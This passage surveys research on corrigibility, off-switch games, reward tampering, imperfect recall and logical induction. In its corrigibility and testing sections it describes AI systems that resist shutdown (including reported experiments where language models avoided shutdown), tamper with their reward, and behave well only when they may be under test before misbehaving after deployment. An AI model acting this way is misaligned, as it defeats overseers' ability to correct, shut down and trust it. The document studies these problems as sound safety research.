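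Earlier in 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues had defended some disobedience because the human may be mistaken, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether such disobedience is desirable. It is desirable if the robot's model of the human is right. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where that model is wrong, so Carey has the stronger argument. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, which is sound advice but assumes that designers can do this correctly the first time.

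The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, an AI has code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the AI knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

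| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best joint plan has the AI sometimes bypass a perfectly rational human. Garber and colleagues also proved that the AI can always defer if the human knows everything it knows. Giving the human only some of the missing information may not help and can make the AI defer less.

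Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch and learn more before deciding. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results hold only if asking the human doesn't lower the payoff. In the worked example, waiting for a perfect judge is no longer worthwhile if asking lowers the payoff by more than 3.2.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects more broadly that the result covers only agents that already try to maximize a human's utility, and that nobody knows how to build one. The paper instead gives a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) adds that deference protects people only if they can tell when to shut a system down and are willing to give up its benefits. Conitzer, who leads FOCAL, explores making shutdown the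 AI's main goal, with useful work as its second choice. An AI that gained a dangerous ability should then be able to use it to reach its off switch quickly. This design deliberately breaks the 2015 requirement that an agent have no reason to cause its own shutdown. Conitzer concedes that it could fail, since an AI might first launch other AIs to make sure that it stays off.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

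The off-switch game analyses one situation, but Everitt, Carey and colleagues at DeepMind, Oxford and Toronto wanted a method for any situation they could draw as a causal influence diagram. Such a diagram has nodes for the agent's decisions, for chance events and for the utility the agent maximizes. Arrows show what affects what, and arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. Analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make decisions, and *Agent Incentives* (2021) used them to predict what a trained system would try to do.

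Their example is a system that picks posts for a user and gets its reward from clicks. The diagram has these arrows:

- original opinions → model of the user's opinions → choice of posts
- original opinions → later opinions
- choice of posts → later opinions → clicks
- choice of posts → clicks

Suppose the system could choose its effect on the user's later opinions separately from every other effect of its choice. If this would change its expected utility, it has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. Formally, let U_{X_d} be the utility when a variable X takes the value it would have had under decision *d*, while the agent otherwise acts as it does. The agent has an incentive to control X if, under every optimal policy, E[U_{X_d}] differs from E[U] given what the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision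 allows such an incentive if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to utility.

A system rewarded for clicks may gain by changing a user's opinions, because the user's later opinions lie on a causal path from its choice of posts to its reward. For example, it may show posts that stir up strong emotions and make clicks easier to predict. The user's original opinions are not on that path, because they were formed before the system chose the posts. The designers can therefore remove the unwanted path by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The system then keeps its incentive to pick posts the user would like but has no incentive to change the user's opinions.

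A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. The arrows also have to be correct, and they are easier to get right for a system's own reward than for its effects on people.

The framework attracted interest partly because it applies to more than shutdown. A related test in the same paper identifies what an optimal decision must respond to. Designers want a system to respond to its shutdown button, but they don't want an admissions system to respond to an applicant's race.

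### Tampering with the reward

An agent that learns from rewards may find it easier to change the reward than to do the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this in a small grid world. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, but the agent's initial reward settings give +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The agent can flip either setting by stepping on a tile. If it visits the user, the user corrects both.

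In the diagram, a path runs from the agent's action through the future settings to its future reward, so the agent may gain by tampering with those settings. Everitt and colleagues compared planning methods that remove or redirect this path.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| It maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| It judges the future by its present settings, and foresees that new settings would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
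| It judges the future by its present settings, and plans as if they will keep guiding it | Accepts the user's correction and collects diamonds |
| It treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended reward | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

The second agent doesn't tamper with its reward, but it won't let anyone fix it. The third accepts correction because it ignores how new settings would change its behavior. Even this depends on assumptions shown in the diagrams, including that the settings have no direct effect on the rest of the world. If others could read the settings, an agent might change them to convince others that it will cooperate, much as programs do when they read each other's code.

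### Human control and provable guarantees

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, used these diagrams to define a version of corrigibility. Their running example is a chatbot that maximizes the time people spend talking to it, and might manipulate a user into staying or open a new window when told to stop. They require three things:

- *Obedience.* If the human asks for shutdown, the system and any subagents shut down.
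- *Vigilance.* The human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the system continue is worse than stopping it.
- *Caution.* Shutting the system down doesn't leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline. This prevents the system from making itself indispensable.

Together, the three conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least neutral. Utility indifference, CIRL and a third earlier method met the definition only under strong assumptions. Carey and Everitt also proposed maximizing reward with these conditions as constraints. This works whenever the constraints can be met, but checking two of them directly requires the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt point out that anyone who had that function could build an agent to maximize it.

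*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), by Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon, presents a design that doesn't need the human's full utility function. The agent has separate scores for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights on these scores are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to defer. In a single round, the agent always waits for approval, because waiting earns +1 on the heaviest score and acting earns −1. Soares and colleagues had warned against such additions, because an agent that still has an incentive to manipulate people will look for methods that the definition of deception misses. Nayebi replies that learning accurate scores is an ordinary machine learning problem.

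The guarantee for repeated rounds is weaker than it looks because it covers only extremely short-sighted agents. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum of the weights, where γ is the value of a reward next round relative to the same reward now. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9. Unless learning and planning are perfect, the bound on the chance of a violation also grows more than ninefold with each round.

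### Uptake outside the original groups

Corrigibility and agent incentives are now common topics among researchers who did not help pose them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses a similar path test to define when an agent intends an outcome. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), from South Korea's AI research programs, applies the diagrams to agents built on language models. By November 2026, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) had cited incentive diagrams, corrigibility and reward tampering as background for a different project.

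The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running, and if its preferences and planning meet six conditions. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad, also a philosopher, argues that such results need many more assumptions before they support fears of catastrophe. He also reviews a 2026 experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to comply cut these rates to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively. DeepMind researchers eliminated the resistance in three models by also telling them how to shut themselves down. Thorstad reasonably concludes that much of the behavior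 came from unclear instructions.

### Successors and self-modification

Academics mostly studied the part of the problem that fits in a fixed model, where the agent, its options and its goal are given and the question is what it gains by resisting correction. They did much less work on the requirement that an agent stay correctable while it builds successors or rewrites itself.

| Work | Treatment of successors |
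|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | The robot can't build any |
| Carey and Everitt | Shutdown counts only if subagents stop too |
| *Corrigibility Transformation* | An extension to the main method addresses them |
| Nayebi | New agents inherit their builder's values by assumption |
| Thorstad | Outside the paper's scope |

Carey and Everitt come closest to the original requirement. They show that causal indifference, a method Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, can lead an agent to avoid building subagents that won't shut down. The agent prepares for a shutdown command without trying to influence whether one comes. But its way of making decisions is fixed. The grid-world agent that accepts correction also has a fixed planning rule. The user can change its reward settings, but nothing changes the rule that makes it indifferent to such changes. The diagrams don't show whether an agent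 able to rewrite that rule would keep it, which is a question about goal preservation.

Nayebi considers agents that an attacker has modified and proves that no program can decide, for every such agent, whether it will ever break the rules. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some arbitrary computation finishes, so a program that could decide every case would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Checking an agent's behavior over a limited number of steps is feasible.

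## Published work on agents that forget

MIRI's 2014 agenda has no heading for imperfect recall, but game theorists were writing about it long before MIRI existed, including Harold Kuhn in 1953. It was mostly a curiosity for a long time, because people don't forget according to rules that anyone can write down. Designers decide what an AI system forgets, so the theory describes such systems better than it describes people.

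Game theorists draw a game as a tree in which each branching point is a decision or a chance event. An information set is a group of decision points that the player can't tell apart, so she has to choose in the same way at all of them. A player has perfect recall if she can always work out from her current information set which sets she has been in and what she did there, and imperfect recall if she sometimes can't. In the extreme case, called absentmindedness, a single path through the tree enters the same information set twice, so she doesn't know whether she has already made this choice.

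### The absentminded driver

The standard example comes from a 1997 article by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A driver has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. The payoff is 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second, and 1 for driving past both.

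If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always drives on, he gets 1. He does better by randomizing. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, the plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A lone player with perfect recall never needs to randomize.

The puzzle is whether he will still want to follow this plan when he reaches an exit. Under the plan he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three of every five exits he reaches are first exits. Suppose he therefore gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first exit. A causal decision theorist assumes that departing from the plan at this exit would not change what the driver does at the other one.

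- Leaving now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
- If he continues from the first exit, he follows the plan at the second, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues from the second exit, he gets 1. Continuing now is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

A driver who follows the best advance plan has no reason to abandon it. But a driver who had planned always to drive on would think he was equally likely to be at either exit, expect a payoff of 2 from leaving and 1 from continuing, and change his mind. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that a causal theorist who forms beliefs from frequencies in this way never has a reason to depart from the best advance plan.

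### What a forgetful car should believe

The driver's belief about which exit he is at is self-locating, meaning it is about his own place in the world. Philosophers usually discuss such beliefs through the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether a sleeper wakes once or twice, and she forgets each awakening. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version, a car's AI takes over when the human driver makes a serious error, such as falling asleep, and afterwards deletes all record of the event. Half of drivers are good and have one such emergency while they own the car, and the other half are bad and have two. The AI has just taken over and must judge how likely it is that its driver is good.

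"Halfers" answer 1/2, because the AI was certain to wake at least once, so it learns nothing from waking. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because across many cars, only one in three awakenings happens with a good driver.

One of these beliefs might seem bound to lead to worse decisions. Suppose handing control back early gains *g* with a good driver and loses 1 each time with a bad one. Always handing it back early gains *g* in half of the cars and loses 2 in the other half, so it is a good policy when *g* is above 2. The table gives the value of *g* above which each kind of reasoner would hand back control.

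| Belief that the driver is good | Causal decision theorist | Evidential decision theorist |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

A causal decision theorist counts only the loss from the present awakening, so the probability must account for the extra awakenings of bad drivers, as a belief of 1/3 does. An evidential decision theorist takes the present choice as evidence of the same choice at the other awakening, and so already counts the loss twice. An evidential theorist with a belief of 1/3 therefore double-counts the second awakening. Thirders decide well with causal decision theory and halfers with evidential decision theory, so betting is not a test of which belief is right. Conitzer and Oesterheld call this a first approximation, because each decision theory has several versions and some of them lead to bad decisions.

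The absentminded driver shows the same dependence. A halfer following the 2/3 plan would assign a probability of 2/3 to being at the first exit. If he reasoned causally, he would value continuing at 5/3 and leaving at 4/3, so he would abandon the best plan.

### Can a causal theorist always keep to the best plan?

In Newcomb's problem, the best plan to make in advance is to take one box, which is also the right choice under updateless decision theory, a proposal from LessWrong. Causal decision theorists take both boxes. But if the predictor works by simulating the chooser, someone facing the boxes can't be sure they aren't the simulation. A causal theorist who assigns a probability of 1/2 to being the simulation expects one-boxing to be better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

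Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far this idea extends. In one example, a woman plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin. The twin has to decide twice and takes a drug that erases her memory. If the woman cooperates with probability *p*, the twin cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. The woman can model her twin as running three simulations of her before each decision, then with probability 5/6 doing what most of them did, and otherwise doing the opposite. There are then six simulations and one real woman, so as a thirder she assigns probability 1/7 to being real.

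An exact story of this kind exists only when the dependence is a suitable polynomial. Cooper and colleagues also give a way to assign self-locating beliefs directly, which works whenever the dependence is differentiable. With those beliefs, causal decision theory permits the best advance plan, though it may permit others too. If the dependence has jumps, then in some cases no reasonable self-locating beliefs give this result.

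The argument is weakest where it relies on this belief even though nobody is running a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if something is sure to act as an agent does, the agent should perhaps treat it as a copy of itself. A causal theorist can reject that premise and keep taking both boxes.

### How hard it is to find a good plan

The driver's payoff, 4*p* − 3*p*², is a polynomial in the probability he chooses. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) use the fact that the payoff in every one-player game with imperfect recall is a polynomial in the player's chosen probabilities, and that any polynomial can be turned into such a game. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial.

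One of their proofs shows that the difficulty comes from forgetting. Take a logical formula with many clauses, each containing three true-or-false variables. The game picks a clause at random, and the player sets its variables one at a time, knowing only which variable she is setting and forgetting everything else. She scores 1 if the clause is true. A plan that always scores 1 exists exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a classic hard problem. With perfect recall, an algorithm can find a lone player's best plan in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

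Because the best plan is so hard to find, researchers also study plans that merely give the player no reason to deviate during the game. In a causal equilibrium, she can't gain by changing her action on one occasion. In an evidential equilibrium, she can't gain by changing how she acts every time she is in a given information set. Every best plan is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, extended the analysis to several players. The table combines both papers' results with earlier ones, for solutions computed to high precision.

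| Solution | One player | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, or Nash equilibrium | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Evidential equilibrium | PLS-complete, if the number of options at each decision is bounded | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Causal equilibrium | CLS-complete | PPAD-complete |

For agents that forget, deciding whether any plan reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, so it is thought to stay hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly.

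Every problem in PLS, PPAD and CLS has a solution, but finding it may take a huge number of steps. PPAD is the class for finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. CLS consists of the problems in both PLS and PPAD, so its problems are no harder than the hardest in either class. A causal equilibrium is a point where a method that keeps moving uphill on the polynomial can stop. For a single player, a computer can find one to moderate precision in polynomial time.

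Games with forgetful players may have no Nash equilibrium because a player can fail to coordinate with herself. In an example from the 2024 paper, a soccer player chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten her first choice. The shot works only if the two choices match. If she favors one side, the goalkeeper covers it. If she picks sides at random, her choices often clash, and she would do better to settle on one side.

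Tewolde and colleagues ask whether causal reasoning is more suitable for agents with limited computing power because causal equilibria are relatively easy to find. However, these equilibria are easier to find partly because they include worse plans. For example, a highway has three exits, and only the third leads home, for a payoff of 6. Everything else pays 0. Always leaving at once is a causal equilibrium worth 0, because driving on just once leads only to the second exit. An evidential reasoner would notice that continuing with probability 2/3 at every exit is better, with an expected payoff of 8/9.

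Experiments suggest that the loss is often small. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built the first benchmark for such problems, with 61 test cases. A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan failed on all but the smaller ones. Among the cases reported in detail, faster methods that look only for a causal equilibrium also found a best plan wherever the solver finished. The strongest of these methods were versions of regret matching, which shifts probability toward actions that would have done better so far. Hart and Mas-Colell described regret matching in 2000, and leading poker programs later relied on it. The standard version achieved or tied for the highest payoff in 70.5% of cases, compared with 44.3% for ordinary gradient ascent. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a game in which all the fast methods do arbitrarily badly.

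Another approach is to look for forgetful games that are easy to solve. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) study games without absentmindedness. In one of their examples, teammates Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails after a die roll. They win if their choices match on an even number or differ on an odd one. Alice has partial information about the roll, while Bob sees neither the roll nor Alice's choice. Treated as one player, the team learns something about the die and then forgets it.

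Neither sees the other's choice, so the game can be treated as if Bob chooses first. The team then forgets only what it did as Bob, and a polynomial-time method exists for games where players forget only their own actions. Gimbert and colleagues proved that every game without absentmindedness has an equivalent of this kind, but the equivalent can be exponentially larger. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (May 2026) also excludes absentmindedness, so neither result covers the driver.

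### Poker, teams and deleted data

Computer scientists had practical reasons to study forgetting before anyone linked it to AI safety. Poker has too many possible positions for a program to analyze in full, so programmers group similar positions together. If the program also forgets unimportant details of earlier rounds, it can divide the positions in the current round into smaller groups. The first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em relied on this technique.

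Game theorists also treat a team with a common goal and little chance to communicate as one forgetful player, as with Alice and Bob. Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller studied such teams in 1997. The description also fits software running on many machines at once. In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues gave the example of a recommendation system on many phones that can't contact one another. If every copy followed the same fixed rule, all users would see the same content and the designers would learn little, so the copies should randomize, like the driver.

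A newer use of forgetful agents is to protect privacy. People may refuse to give their medical history to a system that looks for blood donors unless it deletes the records of everyone it finds unsuitable. The 2026 benchmark has problems of this type, including a game of Battleship in which the player forgets every shot that missed. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lets a player decide, before acting, to use a technology that makes it forget under certain conditions.

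Because of these uses, a paper on imperfect recall could interest referees who had no view about advanced AI. FOCAL's two papers on computational complexity appeared at IJCAI, in 2023 and 2024. Hugo Gimbert, Soumyajit Paul and B. Srivathsan, who work in Bordeaux, Liverpool and Chennai, had already published on the link between imperfect recall and polynomials in 2020. In their 2025 paper, they motivate the work with poker, teams, privacy and limited memory.

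### An AI that can't recognize a test

The safety application uses the same mathematics. Suppose a developer tests an AI once and deploys it only if it behaves well. The AI gets 0 if it misbehaves in the test, 4 if it misbehaves after deployment, and 1 if it behaves well throughout. If it can't tell the test from the real task or remember taking the test, it faces the absentminded driver's problem, with misbehaving in place of leaving the highway. Its best plan is to behave well with probability 2/3 each time.

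With *n* tests, the plan is worth 4*pⁿ* − 3*pⁿ*⁺¹, and the best *p* is 4*n*/(3(*n* + 1)), capped at 1. Two tests raise the best *p* to 8/9, and three raise it to 1, so the AI does best by always behaving well. If misbehaving after deployment were worth 10 instead of 4, raising the best *p* to 1 would take nine tests.

Several papers use the model in this way. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (2024), Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen study a developer who can't punish an AI or restrict its options but can hide whether a task is real. Tests then screen out badly behaved systems and restrain those that get through. Tewolde and colleagues made such problems one of the three classes in their 2026 benchmark, and allowed for several test scenarios and rounds of deployment. An AI may then behave well in one scenario so that it can misbehave in another. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that a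 financial regulator could place copies of trading programs in a simulated market and impose real fines for what they do there.

Forgetting can also benefit the AI itself. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure how much a player gains from perfect memory. Perfect memory would triple the absentminded driver's payoff, from 4/3 to 4. But in their example of an investment bot with a free trial, it leaves both the bot and the customer worse off. A bot that can't tell whether the trial is over has a reason to stay honest, because stealing would probably get it caught during the trial, so the customer trusts it with her money. A bot with perfect memory would behave during the trial and steal afterwards. The customer foresees this and refuses to invest.

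All of this assumes that the AI can't recognize a test, and the papers don't show how to ensure that. Tewolde and colleagues cite the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and changed how the cars ran.

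## Published work on reasoning with limited computation

The absentminded driver lacks information that he once had. Another agent might have all the information it needs but lack the time to work out what follows from it. Researchers call good reasoning under this limit "bounded rationality", but they use the term for two different questions.

The older question is how an agent should choose when thinking uses time and other resources. A route planner, for example, should keep searching only while another minute of search saves more in fuel than the delay costs. Herbert Simon, who proposed the study of bounded rationality, described agents that search until they find an option that meets a preset "aspiration level". Eric Horvitz and others in artificial intelligence took up the question in the 1980s. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, recast it as the designer's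 problem of finding the program that performs best on a given machine. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass later extended game theory to cases where the computation a player uses affects its payoff.

Agent foundations researchers asked what probability an agent should assign to a mathematical statement it has neither proved nor refuted. The older question partly depends on this one, since the route planner has to estimate what another minute of search would find. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Halpern and Pass's agents assign probabilities to the outputs of unfinished computations, even though these estimates can't obey the laws of probability, because obeying them itself takes computation.

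*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the 87,653rd digit of pi. Suppose the digit is a 7. Any statement logically implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Probability theory requires a conclusion to be at least as probable as whatever implies it. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated it. The statistician I. J. Good recognized this problem in 1950, and Leonard Savage and Ian Hacking both wrote about it in 1967, so its academic roots are mostly in statistics and philosophy.

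### Prices for unproved sentences

One traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. This standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker can beat it just by knowing a theorem that it doesn't. Garrabrant and his four co-authors, all at MIRI, therefore limited the bookmaker's computing time too. Their set-up is a stock market:

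- A theorem prover runs in the background and adds to its list of proved sentences every day.
- Each day the reasoner sets prices between $0 and $1 for sentences. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%.
- Traders buy and sell at these prices. Each trader is a program that works out its trades for day *n* in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with *n*.
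- A trader's holdings have a range of possible values, one for each combination of truth values that the proofs so far allow. Once the prover has shown that P or Q is true, for example, one share in each is worth at least $1 in total, even if nobody knows which is true.

A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. A trader exploits those prices if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

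Take the sentences "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7", and suppose that far digits look random to every fast program. If the reasoner kept pricing these sentences at 5 cents, a trader could buy a share in each. It would gain 95 cents on one share in ten and lose 5 cents on each of the others, for an average profit of

0.1 × $0.95 − 0.9 × $0.05 = $0.05 per share.

If the price were 15 cents, a trader could make the same profit by selling. With stakes small enough to survive a run of losses, either trader could profit without limit. So for large *n*, a logical inductor must price the sentence near 10 cents long before the prover computes the digit. Once the prover has computed it, the price moves toward $0 or $1.

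A similar argument shows that the price of every sentence eventually settles. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and make 20 cents each time.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Every day, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds another trader from a list of all efficient traders.
2. It combines the trades of everyone added so far into those of a single large trader, leaving out any trader that can't cover its possible losses.
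3. It searches for prices at which the large trader would buy and sell almost nothing, and announces them.

Such prices always exist because a trader's orders must vary continuously with prices. If any single trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too, but the large trader hardly trades, so no single trader can exploit the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen properties that earlier authors had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed the algorithm to have only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and showed that ten others follow. For example, the reasoner can recognize that two claims exclude each other before it can settle either, and it expects its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. It doesn't become certain of a general law as it sees more instances of it, but no computable method can do this and also be logically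 consistent in the limit.

### Eventual guarantees

All of this holds only in the long run. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices on any finite number of days are replaced with nonsense, so the definition does not guarantee good prices on day 1,000 or day 1,000,000. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and call it "ultimately impractical". Step 3 is part of the problem because it tries out possible prices by brute force.

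According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the theory also gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task, and no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources can do. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't "think about what to think about". It eventually assigns a probability to every sentence without selecting which ones are worth the computation, so it doesn't address the older question of bounded rationality.

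### A theory of choice

An agent could try to use a logical inductor's prices to choose the action with the highest expected reward. Garrabrant explained in 2017 that this runs into the problem of logical counterfactuals, because the agent would also need probabilities for the results of actions it won't take.

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer avoid the problem by scoring only rewards that the agent actually receives. They presented the paper at TARK, a refereed conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge.

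Their agent faces a series of choices. In each round it picks an option, states an estimate of its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- *No overestimation.* In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than its rewards.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The hypothesis's record, which is the running total of reward minus promise over these tests, must fall without limit. Otherwise the agent may turn the hypothesis down only a finite number of times.

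Suppose that each round, option A gives a reward of 1 or 0 according to a new, distant binary digit of pi that the agent can't predict. Option B always gives a reward of 0.6.

One hypothesis recommends B and promises a reward of 0.6. B always pays exactly 0.6, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can't keep rejecting it. From some round on, the agent must estimate at least 0.6, and by the first condition it must also earn at least 0.6 on average. A pays only 0.5 on average, so the agent has to choose B almost every time.

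Another hypothesis recommends A and promises 0.7. It loses 0.2 per test on average, so after 100 tests its record is about −20 and the agent has good reason to reject it. But the agent must keep testing it forever. If the agent tests A in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it makes 100 tests in the first 10,000 rounds and earns an average of about 0.599. After a million rounds the average is about 0.5999, and it continues to approach 0.6.

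If B's reward were only 0.4, a hypothesis that recommended A and promised 0.49 would gain about 0.01 per test. The agent couldn't keep rejecting that hypothesis, so it would have to learn to choose A. A traditional Bayesian theory can only prescribe calculating each digit and then choosing.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. The hypothesis that promises 0.7 for A loses money whenever it wins and soon runs out. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance each round, such as 1, then 1/2, then 1/3. These payments shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit, so even a bankrupt hypothesis eventually gets another test. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the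 hypotheses it covers, and Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable except in trivial cases.

The theory also covers choices whose rewards depend on the agent's own program. In one example, the first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that could work out all the consequences of its own code would contradict itself, because it would always prefer the option it wasn't going to take. The agent in this theory instead learns that the second option gives 0 whenever it takes it.

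Such agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Two of them can also learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round's reward and so has no reason to reward or punish past behavior. The theory guarantees only that each agent does at least as well on average as it could ensure with a single fixed action. Mutual defection also meets that standard, so the theory doesn't predict cooperation.

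Russell's designer would have to find the best program for a given machine, which is usually very hard. Oesterheld and colleagues give a general method for building agents, but it guarantees sensible behavior only in the limit. They say that much of the literature on bounded rationality is too different from their work to compare meaningfully.

### Later work on logical induction

Few refereed papers build on logical induction. MIRI researchers Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues published a short version without proofs at TARK in 2017, titled *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) is the most substantial successor, but one of its three authors, Demski, worked at MIRI.

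Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and Long Tran-Thanh, computer scientists at the University of Warwick, are the clearest newcomers. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) proposes AI systems in which many small programs trade with one another. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe the main results of logical induction and of the 2023 theory as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that nobody can reliably beat the market. The five-page paper appeared at AAMAS, a major conference on software agents, but in a track for speculative ideas.

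In an earlier preprint, *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) call logical induction the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty, but argue that it doesn't use the connection between a general claim and its instances and that it takes a formal theory for granted without explaining why anyone should trust that theory. They add that logical induction is hard to extend to claims about the world.

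They propose a betting game instead. Someone who holds a share in "some number has property P" may choose a finite list of numbers and exchange the share for one in "at least one number on the list has property P". For "every number has property P", the opponent chooses the list, and the new claim is that all the numbers on it have the property. The exchanges continue until a calculation can settle the claim. The price of a claim is what traders will pay to play the game.

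Researchers have also tested whether a trader could make a guaranteed profit by betting against a language model's forecasts. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, the trader can sell it a $1 bet on each for $1.20 in total and pay out at most $1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) found that models with fewer such inconsistencies tended to forecast better, but that making a model's answers more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate. A model that answers 50% to everything would pass several of the tests but wouldn't be a logical inductor, because the traders in logical induction can also profit from patterns in which sentences turn out to be true.

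Paleka and colleagues don't cite logical induction, although one of them also co-wrote the Warwick papers. Dragonevskiy's preprint *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) does credit it. Dragonevskiy trained small language models against a trader that looks for guaranteed profits by betting on only a few related claims at a time. Training reduced the profit available from a claim and its negation about a hundredfold, but half the runs ended with uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy added a term that rewarded accuracy. In the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, much of the apparent consistency came from near-total confidence on most questions.

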